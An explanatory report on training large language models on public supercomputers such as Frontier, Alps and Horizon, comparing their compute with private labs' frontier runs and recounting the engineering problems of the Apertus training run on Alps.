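# Training large AI models on public supercomputers and at national laboratories

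## Public supercomputers, national laboratories and what it takes to train a large model

A public supercomputer is a large computer that a government or university owns or mainly pays for, and that many researchers share. Governments bought most of these machines to run scientific simulations, such as those of weather, combustion and nuclear warheads. More recently, public research teams have also used them to train large language models, which are neural networks that learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. Several of the biggest machines are at national laboratories, which are government-owned research institutions. Private labs such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI train their models in much larger AI data centres that work differently day to day.

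### A shared machine

The building block of a supercomputer is the node, a server with ordinary processors (CPUs), memory and, in most recent large designs, several accelerators. An accelerator is a chip that does a great many simple arithmetic operations at once; most are graphics processors, or GPUs. A fast network, the interconnect, ties the nodes together so that thousands of them can work on one problem. Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, has 9,856 nodes according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Frontier User Guide*, each with one 64-core CPU and four AMD MI250X accelerators. (The name has nothing to do with "frontier models", the general-purpose models at or near the highest capability available at the time.)

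Public supercomputers and company AI data centres both have nodes, accelerators and an interconnect, but they differ most in how people get to use them. A private lab can give a whole building to one training run for months. On Frontier, a researcher connects to one of 17 login nodes, which many people share for editing and compiling code, and submits a job, which is a script requesting a number of nodes for a length of time. A scheduler holds the job in a queue until enough nodes are free. Many research centres use a scheduler called Slurm, which, according to Virginia Tech's *Slurm Overview*, also records usage and enforces each group's limits.

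Those accounts are measured in node-hours, where one node-hour is one node used for one hour. Some centres and most AI papers use GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one accelerator used for one hour. A Frontier node has four accelerators, so one node-hour equals four GPU-hours. A team that reserves 2,000 Frontier nodes for eight hours uses 16,000 node-hours of its allocation (the computing time it won by application), even if its code runs poorly or fails to run.

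Centres also cap the length of a single job so that nobody blocks the queue. The Ohio Supercomputer Center's *Scheduling Policies and Limits*, for example, allows 168 hours for a job on one node and 96 hours for a job on several. Four days is ample for many simulations, but a large training run takes weeks, so the team has to save the model's state to disk, let the job end, queue again and resume. Oak Ridge deletes files older than 90 days from Frontier's main file system, so the team can't keep saved files there indefinitely.

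### Why a TOP500 rank says little about training

The hardware also reflects what the buyers wanted. Simulations need high precision because they may take millions of small steps, each starting from the rounded result of the one before, so errors accumulate. They use 64-bit numbers (FP64, or "double precision"), which carry about 16 significant decimal digits. Training needs less precision. Each training step adjusts the model's weights, the numbers it learns, in a direction estimated from a small sample of the text. That estimate is already noisy, so some rounding error usually does no harm. Most large training runs therefore do the bulk of their arithmetic in 16 bits or fewer, commonly in a format called BF16 that carries only two or three decimal digits.

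FP16 uses the same number of bits as BF16 but covers a narrower range of magnitudes, so very small values can fall below its range. Oak Ridge warns users that the MI250X turns such values into zeros and that some models then fail to converge. It says BF16 is the safer choice.

The chip area that a multiplier needs grows roughly with the square of the number of significant bits, which is 53 for FP64 and 8 for BF16, so about forty BF16 multipliers fit in the space of one FP64 multiplier. Memory and network links can also move four times as many BF16 numbers per second as FP64 numbers. Chip makers have made most of their recent gains in short formats like BF16.

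The TOP500, the best-known ranking of supercomputers, measures none of this. Every June and November it ranks machines by their speed on High Performance Linpack (HPL), which times the solution of a very large system of linear equations in 64-bit arithmetic. Scores are given in petaflops (10^15 operations per second) or exaflops (10^18). LineShine in Shenzhen led the November 2026 list with 2.198 exaflops, followed by the American machines El Capitan, Frontier and Aurora, and then Germany's JUPITER (Xinhua, *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking*, 2026).

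Frontier and Horizon, a newer machine at the University of Texas at Austin, show how badly the rank can mislead. Frontier ranked third with 1.353 exaflops, a figure that Scientific American's *China’s LineShine supercomputer tops global rankings* also gave for June. Horizon ranked 24th with 132 petaflops, according to Yarbrough's *Horizon Opens to Early Users* (2026), so Frontier's score was about ten times as high. Frontier's lead is probably much smaller in BF16. AMD rates the MI250X at about 383 teraflops (0.383 petaflops), which comes to roughly 15 exaflops for all of Frontier. Yarbrough gives 20 exaflops for Horizon's 4,000 Nvidia GPUs, but that is probably too high for ordinary training, since 5 petaflops per chip matches Nvidia's rating with "sparsity", a shortcut that skips zeros in a pattern ordinary training does not produce. Without the shortcut, Horizon has about 10 exaflops,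 and Frontier's figure is about one and a half times as high.

The reversal is even sharper when individual chips are compared. A Horizon GPU peaks at about 35 teraflops in 64-bit arithmetic (FP64), less than the roughly 48 of the older MI250X in Frontier, but it is about six and a half times as fast as the MI250X in BF16. The chips in Lux, a new machine at Oak Ridge National Laboratory that ranks 14th, are also much faster at low precision. The laboratory lists 78 teraflops per chip in FP64 and 5 petaflops in FP8, an eight-bit format that some training runs now use.

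Another benchmark, HPL-MxP, lets a machine do most of the work in low precision and then refine the answer to 64-bit accuracy. El Capitan, Aurora and Frontier led that ranking in November 2025, and TOP500 (2025) placed a company machine, SoftBank's CHIE-4 in Japan, fifth with 3.3 exaflops. This test is closer to the arithmetic of training, but it still solves equations and doesn't require a machine to load a stream of text or run for weeks. 64-bit tests also rank machines differently from one another. TOP500's *HPCG* (2026) ranking, which depends heavily on how fast a machine moves data through memory, puts Japan's Fugaku third, ahead of Frontier, although Fugaku is only ninth on HPL. LineShine leads both lists, but it runs HPCG at one hundredth of its HPL speed.

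The list is also incomplete because owners choose whether to submit a result. Morgan (2026), in *AMD And Nvidia Are Neck And Neck In HPC Supercomputing*, names two Chinese exascale machines, OceanLight and Tianhe-3A, that have no official TOP500 results, and complains that cloud and telecoms companies fill many places on the list with machines that do no real scientific computing. Only 27 of the 500 systems were new in November 2026, the fewest ever. Shilov (2026), in *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown*, links this to AI data centres absorbing the new hardware. Companies that have just installed large numbers of accelerators have little reason to interrupt their work to run Linpack.

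### National laboratories and the other owners

The US Department of Energy (DOE) has 17 national laboratories. They are now central to the Genesis Mission, a programme begun in November 2025 to "accelerate discovery science, strengthen national security, and drive energy innovation", according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *The Genesis Mission*.

Contractors run all but one of the 17 DOE national laboratories. The government owns the site and provides most of the budget, while a company, a university or a partnership of the two employs the staff and manages the laboratory under a contract that DOE can put out to tender again. This arrangement dates back to the Manhattan Project. The contractor at Oak Ridge is UT-Battelle (Oak Ridge National Laboratory, 2025), a partnership between the University of Tennessee and Battelle, a non-profit research organisation. The staff who run Frontier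 are therefore UT-Battelle employees, not civil servants, though DOE sets their mission and pays for the machine.

The laboratories that matter most for training fall into two groups. Oak Ridge, Argonne (near Chicago) and Lawrence Berkeley in California belong to DOE's Office of Science and do mostly open research. They run their big computers as user facilities, where scientists from universities, companies and other countries can apply for time. Those who intend to publish normally pay nothing. Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia belong to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the DOE agency responsible for nuclear weapons. The United States has not carried out a nuclear test explosion since 1992, so these three laboratories vouch for the ageing stockpile largely by simulation, which is why Livermore has El Capitan. Much of their computing is classified.

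The hardware is nearly the same in both groups. Frontier and El Capitan are both HPE Cray machines with AMD accelerators and a Slingshot network, so a model that runs on one could run on the other with modest changes to the code. The groups differ more in who may log in and what may leave the building afterwards.

Outside DOE, the National Science Foundation (NSF) pays for supercomputers at American universities. Horizon, at the Texas Advanced Computing Center, is NSF's largest investment in computing so far. In Europe, the EU and participating states buy and share machines through EuroHPC, a joint undertaking whose systems include JUPITER at Jülich in Germany and LUMI in Finland. Switzerland's national centre, CSCS in Lugano, belongs to the university ETH Zurich and runs a machine called Alps. The British government has put its main AI machines at universities. The largest is Isambard-AI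 at Bristol.

Japan's best-known machine is Fugaku, at the research institute RIKEN in Kobe. It has Fujitsu-designed CPUs and no accelerators. Morgan counts eight national computing centres in China. The one in Shenzhen houses LineShine, which also uses only CPUs, in this case 304-core processors of Chinese design. Morgan reads this as a response to China's need for home-grown chips, since an all-CPU machine is simpler to design and the country has the space and electricity to make it very big. LineShine's HPL score does not show how well it would train a language model.

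### What each stage of training demands

Training a language model takes several stages, and a machine that suits one may be awkward for another.

Data preparation comes first. The team gathers text, removes duplicates and junk, and splits the rest into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. This needs storage and many CPUs but hardly any accelerators. Except in the search for duplicates, each node can usually process its share of the documents without waiting for the others, so scientific centres are good at this work. Frontier's file system holds 679 petabytes, far more than any text collection needs.

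Pre-training accounts for most of the computation in a typical public project. The model processes a batch of text and predicts each next token. The software then measures the error, calculates how a small change in each weight would reduce it, and adjusts all the weights slightly. This process repeats hundreds of thousands of times, each time with the next batch. The accelerators have to combine their results at every step, so one slow or broken chip delays all the others.

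A common rule of thumb puts the training compute, the total number of operations, at

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ the number of tokens. A model with 70 billion weights that reads 15 trillion tokens needs about $6.3 \times 10^{24}$ operations. No run reaches the peak speed of its chips, and the share that it does reach is its utilisation. If such a run had all of Horizon to itself, at 10 exaflops and a utilisation of 40%, it would take 18 days. Under a limit like Ohio's that means five jobs in a row, with no waiting in between and nothing breaking.

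Memory is the other constraint. Standard training keeps about 16 bytes in memory for every weight: two for the weight itself, two for its current adjustment, and twelve for a more precise copy and some running averages. For 70 billion weights, that is 1.1 terabytes. A Frontier node has 512 gigabytes of accelerator memory, so this data alone needs at least three nodes. A Lux node has eight GPUs with 288 gigabytes each, so one node is enough. When a model is spread over several nodes, they exchange data over the interconnect, which can carry 100 gigabytes per second out of a Frontier node and about four times that out of a Lux node.

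Fine-tuning continues the same process on a much smaller and more carefully chosen set of texts, such as questions with good answers or the literature of one science. Adjusting all the weights takes as much memory per weight as before, but fine-tuning uses far fewer tokens. It can therefore run on a handful of nodes in a few hours or days, and public queues were designed for jobs of that size.

Reinforcement learning is a worse fit for supercomputers. The model attempts a task many times, a program or a second model scores the attempts, and training makes the successful kind more likely. Much of the time goes into generating text one token at a time, which depends more on how fast the chip can read its memory than on how fast it can multiply. If the task is to write software, another system must also run that software safely and report the result. All these parts must keep running together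 for days and exchange messages, whereas batch schedulers are designed for jobs that start, compute and stop. Lux offers Kubernetes, a system from commercial cloud computing that keeps long-lived services running, alongside the batch scheduler Slurm. However, Oak Ridge warns that a "full system" job on Lux may get fewer than 4,000 GPUs because persistent services will occupy some nodes.

### The main machines in late 2026

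The table below covers the public machines that matter most for training in the United States and Europe. The first five were in the top ten in June (Frontier Enterprise, 2026) and remained there in November, when TOP500 (2026) recorded no change in the ten. Lux is the newest. AMD, which is paying for part of it, had expected the first funded projects to start in October, and *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer* (Amir, 2026) reported it live on 20 November.

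| Machine | Owner and site | Accelerator | Number of chips | Status, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| El Capitan | DOE/NNSA, Lawrence Livermore | AMD MI300A | about 45,000 | Operating, 2nd on TOP500; weapons work |
| Frontier | DOE, Oak Ridge | AMD MI250X | 39,424 | Operating, 3rd |
| Aurora | DOE, Argonne | Intel Data Center GPU Max | 63,744 | Operating, 4th |
| JUPITER | EuroHPC, Jülich (Germany) | Nvidia Grace Hopper | about 24,000 | Operating, 5th |
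| Alps | CSCS, Lugano (Switzerland) | Nvidia Grace Hopper | about 10,750 | Operating, in the top ten |
| LUMI | EuroHPC, Kajaani (Finland) | AMD MI250X | about 11,900 | Opened 2022; successor due in 2027 |
| Isambard-AI | UK government-funded, University of Bristol | Nvidia Grace Hopper | 5,448 | Opened in full in 2025 |
| Lux | DOE with AMD, Oak Ridge | AMD MI355X | just over 4,000 | Live since November 2026, 14th |
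| Horizon | NSF-funded, University of Texas at Austin | Nvidia Grace Blackwell | 4,000 | Open to early users, 24th; CPU nodes due early 2027 |

Not all of this capacity is open to researchers who apply. Half the time on Lux goes to the Genesis Mission and half to paying partners. Rißka reports in *LUMI AI Factory* that LUMI's successor, LUMI-AI, will cost €387.8 million and use AMD's MI430X. DOE also has larger machines on the way with company partners, including Solstice at Argonne.

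Chip counts are hard to compare because sources define a "chip" differently. Each MI250X has two processors in one package, and the software on Frontier treats them as separate GPUs, so some papers give Frontier nearly 79,000 GPUs and others half that number. The MI300A and Grace Hopper each combine a CPU and a GPU in one package. El Capitan's count comes from dividing the 11,340,000 "cores" that TOP500 (2026) lists by 252, because each MI300A counts as 24 CPU cores and 228 GPU units. The age of the chips matters more than how they are counted, since Lux has about a tenth as many accelerators as Frontier but roughly two thirds of its peak BF16 speed.

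## How far public machines fall short of frontier training runs

The easiest way to measure the gap between public machines and private labs is to compare the compute used in their training runs. Training compute can be estimated as $C \approx 6ND$, where $N$ is the number of weights (parameters) and $D$ is the number of training tokens.

The 6 comes from counting the operations that one weight needs for one token. Making a prediction takes two, because the software multiplies the weight by an input and adds the product to a running sum. Working backwards from the error takes about four more, because the software calculates both how the weight affected the error and how much of the error to pass back to the previous layer. The rule leaves out attention, the step in which the model compares tokens with one another, but this adds little unless the texts are very long.

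Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which divide most of their weights into blocks called experts and send each token through only a few of them. For these models, $N$ must count only the active weights, those that a single token passes through. A model with a trillion weights, 50 billion of them active, takes about as much computation per token as an ordinary model with 50 billion weights, but the machine still has to hold all trillion weights in memory.

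### The Apertus run on Alps

Apertus is a fully open model, published with its weights, training code and data recipe, that Swiss universities and the national computing centre CSCS released in September 2025. The engineers' own account comes from Coles, Schuppli and colleagues (2026), in *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps*. The largest version has 70 billion weights, all of them active. Once the engineers had got the run stable, it processed about 723 tokens per second on each GPU, on up to 4,096 GPUs at once. By the rule, each GPU was therefore doing

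$$6 \times (70 \times 10^{9}) \times 723 \approx 3.0 \times 10^{14}$$

operations per second. The GPUs in Alps belong to Nvidia's H100 class, which peaks at $9.89 \times 10^{14}$ in 16-bit arithmetic, so the utilisation was about 31%.

The run took a little over 6 million GPU-hours. With 3,600 seconds in an hour, that makes

$$(3.0 \times 10^{14}) \times (6 \times 10^{6}) \times 3600 \approx 6.6 \times 10^{24}\ \text{FLOP}.$$

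The size of the training data offers a rough check. Coles and colleagues report about 63 terabytes of tokenised text. If each token takes four bytes, that is nearly 16 trillion tokens, and training a model with 70 billion weights on them once takes about $6.6 \times 10^{24}$ operations, close to the first estimate. The Close agreement is partly luck, since the run was slower in its early weeks and the GPU-hours are rounded, but the order of magnitude is reliable.

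Training Apertus, a very large project for a shared machine, took six million GPU-hours over roughly three months. That averages about 2,800 GPUs, a quarter of the 10,752 Grace Hopper chips in Alps, which left most of the machine to other users. The total was about 6% of the GPU-hours those chips could supply in a year.

### The largest private runs

Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks the computing used for AI, estimates that xAI used about $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP to train Grok 4, released in July 2025. That is about 76 times the Apertus figure.

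Estimates like this are much less certain than the one for Apertus, because private labs seldom publish the number of weights or tokens. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, Epoch AI started from Anthropic's comment that training cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" and arrived at $3.4 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, with a range from $1.1 \times 10^{25}$ to $1.0 \times 10^{26}$. An error of that size in the Grok 4 figure would change the ratio a lot but still leave a large gap.

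OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has replaced Grok 4 as the largest training run with a public compute figure. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a New York Times count of nearly an octillion ($10^{27}$) calculations, which would make the run about twice as large as Grok 4's and 150 times as large as that of Apertus. The count is believable given the reported hardware. According to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman called it the company's first run on more than 100,000 GPUs, and Nvidia's chief executive said that they were Grace Blackwell chips. At the utilisation of the Apertus run, 100,000 of those chips would need about five months to do that many calculations.

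These two runs are not outliers. In February 2025, Grok-3 became the first model in Epoch AI's data to pass $10^{26}$ FLOP, and Epoch AI projected around 30 such models by the start of 2027.

Epoch AI finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a plausible range of fourfold to sixfold. At that pace, the 76-fold gap amounts to two and a half to three years, so Apertus used about as much compute as a leading private lab would have used in late 2022 or early 2023. This comparison doesn't directly measure the model's quality, because data and methods had improved in the meantime.

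### How long a public machine would need

If CSCS gave every Grace Hopper chip in Alps to a single run, and each chip worked as fast as in the Apertus run, they would together do about $3.3 \times 10^{18}$ operations per second. At that rate, a run the size of Grok 4 would take nearly five years.

Nobody would start such a run, because chips, training methods and budgets would all improve while it was under way. Past a certain length, a team finishes sooner, or with a better model, if it waits and starts later on newer hardware. Epoch AI puts the limit at about nine months under a simple model of this trade-off. Nine months on the whole of Alps would yield about $7.7 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, 15% of the Grok 4 figure, and would shut out every other user of those chips. Even that figure is optimistic, because adding GPUs brings diminishing returns. When Coles and colleagues kept the amount of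 text per step fixed and spread the work over more GPUs, efficiency fell to around 80% at 4,096 GPUs.

The result is very different for Solstice, the machine planned for Argonne National Laboratory with 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell GPUs. At 31% utilisation, a training run the size of Grok 4's would take 84 days with B200s or 75 days with GB200s. These estimates use 16-bit peaks, without the sparsity shortcut, of about $2.25 \times 10^{15}$ operations per second for a B200 and $2.5 \times 10^{15}$ for each GPU in a GB200, as implied by entries in a cluster database from Epoch AI.

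The table extends the calculation to some other public machines. Each run in it uses the whole machine, and peak speeds come from chip counts and makers' ratings. The 31% rate was measured only on Alps and is assumed for the other machines.

| Machine | 16-bit peak (exaflops) | Run the size of Apertus | Run the size of Grok 4 | Run the size of GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon | 10 | 25 days | 5.2 years | 10 years |
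| Alps | 11 | 23 days | 4.9 years | 9.7 years |
| Frontier | 15 | 16 days | 3.4 years | 6.8 years |
| JUPITER | 24 | 10 days | 2.2 years | 4.3 years |
| El Capitan | 44 | 6 days | 1.2 years | 2.3 years |
| Solstice (planned) | 225–250 | about a day | about 80 days | about 160 days |

Of these machines, only Solstice could finish either of the two private runs within nine months. El Capitan comes closest among those now operating, but it is used mainly for weapons work. Another reason all the times are probably too short is that private labs now put a lot of computing into reinforcement learning, where utilisation is lower.

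Solstice would be large enough for a 2025 frontier training run if its company partners let one project use the whole machine. By the time it is running, frontier runs will be larger. PC Gamer reports that OpenAI already plans to bring another 400,000 GPUs online.

### How companies overtook governments

Public machines were ahead in 2019, when the most powerful known AI machine was Summit, a government computer at Oak Ridge with 27,648 GPUs. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) traced what happened next by building a dataset of about 500 machines that began operating between 2019 and early 2025.

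No official register of AI supercomputers exists, so the researchers compiled their own list from automated Google searches, company announcements, existing lists and TOP500 entries with many GPUs. They then looked up each machine's chips, owner, location and starting date by hand. To count as an AI supercomputer, a machine had to be on one campus, contain chips suited to AI training and have at least 1% of the performance of the leading machine at the time. They measured performance as the chips' advertised peak speed, without sparsity.

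Governments and universities owned about 60% of the total performance in the dataset in 2019 and about 15% in 2025. The companies' share rose from under 40% to about 80%, and machines with mixed ownership made up the rest. Public computing still grew in absolute terms. The leading public machines became 1.9 times as powerful each year, faster than the historical growth of the top machine on the TOP500, but the leading company machines became 2.7 times as powerful each year. At those rates, the ratio between them doubles roughly every two years. Using a later version of the data, Epoch AI found nearly the same growth rates for the total performance of all machines in each sector, 1.8 for public machines and 2.7 for company machines.

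By March 2025 the leading machine was xAI's Colossus in Memphis. It had 200,000 chips, its hardware cost an estimated $7 billion, and it needed about 300 megawatts of power. Summit had cost about $200 million in 2025 dollars and needed 13 megawatts. El Capitan, the largest public machine, had 22% of Colossus's performance. Pilz and colleagues attribute the change mainly to money. After models such as GPT-3 showed that large training runs could lead to products, companies spent new investment on more and better chips, while budgets for government machines grew slowly.

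The dataset covers only 10–20% of the AI computing that fits the definition, and the coverage is uneven. It includes about half of Meta's capacity and none of Apple's. Because the coverage is so low, adding one large machine can shift the shares noticeably. Governments are more open about their computers than companies, so the public share was probably even lower than 15%. The 1% rule may understate the public share by excluding small university clusters, but these would add little computing power. The fall from 60% is so large that correcting for these problems is unlikely to reverse it. The figure for 2025 is best read as well under a fifth.

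Peak speed is also an imperfect guide to what a machine can train, because it counts chips in full even when they are mostly used for other work, such as running climate models on a public computer or answering customers' questions on a company cluster.

### Who owns and who uses the chips

More recent data count chips instead of machines, which partly avoids the problem of secrecy about individual sites. The unit is the H100-equivalent, which expresses each chip's peak 8-bit speed as a number of Nvidia H100s. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. These data also omit some owners.

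OpenAI and Anthropic own very little hardware and rent most of what they need from cloud companies. Google and Meta own huge numbers of chips but also use them for advertising, recommendations and, in Google's case, outside customers. Ownership is therefore a poor guide to how much computing power a developer has available. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that amount for five developers in December 2025, using financial filings, analysts' figures and disclosures about electrical power. Alps is a convenient yardstick because each of its 10,752 main chips is roughly one H100-equivalent.

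| Developer | H100-equivalents, December 2025 | 90% range | Multiple of Alps |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 162 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 147 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 111 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 93 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 57 |

These totals include the chips that serve users. In 2025 OpenAI used about half of its computing for that and half for research and development, so its researchers had roughly 80 times the capacity of Alps. OpenAI's total had grown about 17-fold in two years. A public machine normally keeps the same chips for several years after it opens, so it falls further behind every month.

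Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. At that rate, Anthropic spends the price of LUMI's successor (€387.8 million) about every four days, though much of the money goes toward serving customers.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) tentatively estimates that the same five developers used less than half of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, when 12 to 16 million H100-equivalents were in operation. If that is roughly right, a government could in principle rent the chips for a frontier-sized run, as OpenAI and Anthropic do, instead of building a supercomputer first. It would be bidding against those same companies, and the price of a GPU-hour rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026.

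### Most research computing goes into experiments

Comparing finished runs leaves out most of what a private lab spends on research. Before a large run, its researchers test data mixtures, model designs and training settings at smaller scales, generate artificial training text, and train models they never release. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated what share of the total goes to final runs.

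They had unusually good evidence for two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their research computing bills when they went public in January 2026. For the other half of the comparison, they took the estimated training compute of each released model and converted it into money:

$$\text{cost} = \frac{\text{FLOP}}{\text{peak speed} \times \text{utilisation} \times 3600} \times \text{price per GPU-hour}$$

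Final training runs made up an estimated 22.6% of research computing costs at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. These estimates assume a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour and a utilisation of 15–35% for ordinary training, less for reinforcement learning. The calculation was repeated many times with different values to see how much the results varied. An earlier estimate for OpenAI in 2024 was 9.6%, or about $500 million out of $5 billion.

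At the same prices, the 6 million GPU-hours for Apertus's final run would have cost $9 million to $18 million. OpenAI's final runs in 2024 cost roughly 30 to 55 times as much, and its whole research computing bill was 280 to 550 times as much. The second comparison slightly overstates the gap, because the Swiss team also ran tests and trained a version with 8 billion weights. But the team could not have matched OpenAI's ratio of total research computing to final runs, about ten to one, on Alps. That would have taken 60 million GPU-hours, nearly two thirds of what the machine's Grace Hopper chips can supply in a year.

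Comparing spending also exaggerates the difference in actual computation, as Denain and Wu point out, because experiments waste more chip time on waiting, debugging and failed jobs than a final run does. The extra spending still gives a lab the freedom to make expensive mistakes. According to Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could already do 23 runs the size of GPT-4's each month in December 2025. Alps would need more than two months for one. A team with a single large attempt has to choose cautiously and gets only one test of its choice.

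A follower may need fewer experiments, though, because it can read what others publish, study or train on the output of their models, or learn that something is possible. The Apertus team built its training code on Nvidia's Megatron-LM and used Alibaba's Qwen3-32B to label its fine-tuning data. If this saves a lot of work, followers should spend a larger share of their computing on final runs. MiniMax fits this prediction but Z.ai does not, and three companies are too few to settle the question. MiniMax's share also falls to about 12% without its video models, whose training costs are especially uncertain.

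### A fixed level of ability gets cheaper

The comparisons so far have been with the largest training run of the day, which keeps growing. Public machines do much better against a fixed level of ability. Epoch AI finds that the price of running a model at a given level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the level. According to Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, that is faster than for any other transformative technology in history.

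Those are prices for using a model, and training costs may not fall at the same rate, but many of the causes are the same. Pilz and colleagues cite a general gain of about 38% a year in 16-bit speed per chip. Researchers also find better data and training methods, so a smaller model can do what once took a large one, and smaller models are cheaper to train and run. A run like Apertus, which used a quarter of Alps for three months, would take about a day on Solstice.

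Z.ai has come much closer to the frontier than its modest computing budget alone would suggest. Its research computing cost $216 million in the year to mid-2025, less than LUMI's successor will cost. In October 2026 Epoch AI ranked the company's GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model on its index of cybersecurity skills, six to seven months behind the best closed models. That index covers only one field, and the company has probably spent more since mid-2025. Z.ai also had staff who do little besides train models, and it could rent chips whenever it needed them.

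Private labs benefit from the same efficiency gains and use them for larger runs, so the gains do not by themselves let a public team catch up. They matter most to a team with a fixed goal, such as a model that works well with a country's languages or the literature of one science. The computing such a team needs falls every year, even as its share of the world's chips shrinks.

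## Running a long training job on a shared scientific machine

A training run takes longer than its total operations divided by the machine's speed, because chips fail, jobs hit time limits, and other researchers use the same disks and network. Apertus is the best-documented case. The Swiss team began preparing in 2024, pre-trained the models from March to early August 2025, and released them in early September. Coles and colleagues, most of whom work at CSCS, describe what went wrong and how they fixed it.

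### Preparing the data and software

CSCS uses software to divide the nodes of Alps into separate clusters, such as one for weather and climate work and another for machine learning. Engineers can change drivers and settings for one group of users without affecting the rest. During the Apertus run, the machine-learning cluster had about 1,500 nodes with four GPUs each, according to the models' technical report, *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025).

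Before training started, the team wanted to leave out websites whose owners object to AI crawlers, which owners indicate in a file called robots.txt. Someone launched a large crawl from inside CSCS to fetch up-to-date copies of these files. CSCS has an outside connection of 400 gigabits per second, enough to put a serious load on an internet provider. Several providers' systems raised alerts because the requests looked like a distributed denial-of-service attack, in which an attacker floods a target with traffic. If the providers had blacklisted CSCS's addresses, researchers in every other field who relied on the centre would also have lost access to outside services. CSCS has since changed its procedures and monitoring.

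The final conversion of the text into tokens needed only about 60 node-hours, less than two minutes of the GPU nodes' combined time. But it read and wrote so much data that the shared file system was temporarily less available to other users, and the team had to coordinate with CSCS staff. A centre that allocates only node-hours would not account for this kind of load.

The researchers' new activation function, a small formula that the model applies between layers, also caused trouble. Their version did not work with the compiler in PyTorch, the standard training software. CSCS engineers wrote a replacement directly for Nvidia's GPUs, and it ran about 20% faster.

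### Five faults and their repairs

To fit the 70-billion-parameter model into memory, the team split every layer across the four GPUs of a node and placed successive groups of layers on different nodes. It then ran many copies of this arrangement in parallel, each on different text. Because the copies advance in step, a slow disk read or a late message anywhere holds up thousands of GPUs.

In the first weeks, training speed varied widely between jobs, even with identical settings. Much of the variation came from storage, because training shared a file system with unrelated jobs and slowed down when they used it heavily. The engineers moved the training text to flash drives, which handle many small reads well, and the model's saved state to hard disks, which are good at long continuous writes. This made the speed much steadier for the 70-billion-parameter model. The problem came back with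 the 8-billion-parameter model, because a smaller model processes text faster and so reads more data per second, even on fewer nodes.

The network was also slower than it should have been. When the engineers timed exchanges between GPUs, performance dropped at large node counts. Some small control messages were travelling in the same traffic class as ordinary data and got stuck behind it when the network was congested. The fix was to give these messages the right class in libfabric, the library that programs use to reach the network. Libfabric 2.2 includes the change, so other centres that use the same Slingshot network, such as Oak Ridge, can benefit from it.

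A race condition in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, also kept crashing whole nodes during long jobs. This kind of error appears only when two operations happen in an unlucky order. A Linux developer had published a fix in 2022, but the newest kernel that CSCS had validated for Alps still lacked it. The engineers built their own version of the fix into Nvidia's driver instead of waiting for a new kernel.

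The strangest failures involved memory, which Grace Hopper chips pool across the CPU and GPU. Linux normally keeps copies of recently read files in spare memory, and on these chips it sometimes put them in the GPU's part. A defect then stopped Linux from clearing the copies when the training program needed the space, so the program ran out of memory on different nodes each time. The engineers cleared the copies before every job and made the scheduler reject any node where the program could not claim at least 90% of the GPU memory. Copies could still build up during a job until Nvidia fixed the defect in a later driver.

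Finally, jobs crashed as they started. Training software compiles some of its GPU code at run time, and Nvidia's compiler occasionally failed. The failure was too rare to reproduce reliably in small tests, but almost every start failed at full scale because a single crash stops the whole job. The team packaged a newer compiler with its software and later moved to a release in which Nvidia had fixed the error.

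Only the storage problem clearly came from sharing the machine. The memory and compiler faults were in Nvidia's software or its interaction with Linux, so a company with the same chips and software versions could have had them too. Sharing may have made the kernel fault last longer, since a centre that serves many fields has good reason to change its operating system slowly.

### How often to save

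Restarting from the beginning after each failure would ruin a run of several months, so the software saves checkpoints at regular intervals. Each checkpoint is a copy of everything needed to resume: the weights, the running averages and the position in the data. After a failure, the team loses only the work done since the last checkpoint.

Saving too often wastes time on saving, and saving too rarely wastes time on repeating lost work. Let $s$ be the time that a save costs, $T$ the interval between saves and $M$ the average time between failures. Saving takes up a share $s/T$ of the run. A failure strikes, on average, halfway through an interval and destroys $T/2$ of work, which happens once every $M$. The total share lost is therefore about

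$$\frac{s}{T} + \frac{T}{2M},$$

and it is smallest when the two terms are equal, which gives

$$T = \sqrt{2sM}.$$

This is Young's formula from 1974. *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function* (Saxena, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2024) derives it in a similar way. Daly's version, which *Optimal Checkpointing Period* (2013) presents alongside Young's, also includes restart time. The correction is small when failures are hours apart and restarts take minutes.

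The Apertus team used the Young–Daly formula and saved every 250 steps. In the later part of the run, each step processed 16.8 million tokens, so 250 steps covered 4.2 billion. At 723 tokens per second on each of 4,096 GPUs, the interval was

$$\frac{250 \times 16.8 \times 10^{6}}{4096 \times 723} \approx 1{,}420 \text{ seconds},$$

or about 24 minutes.

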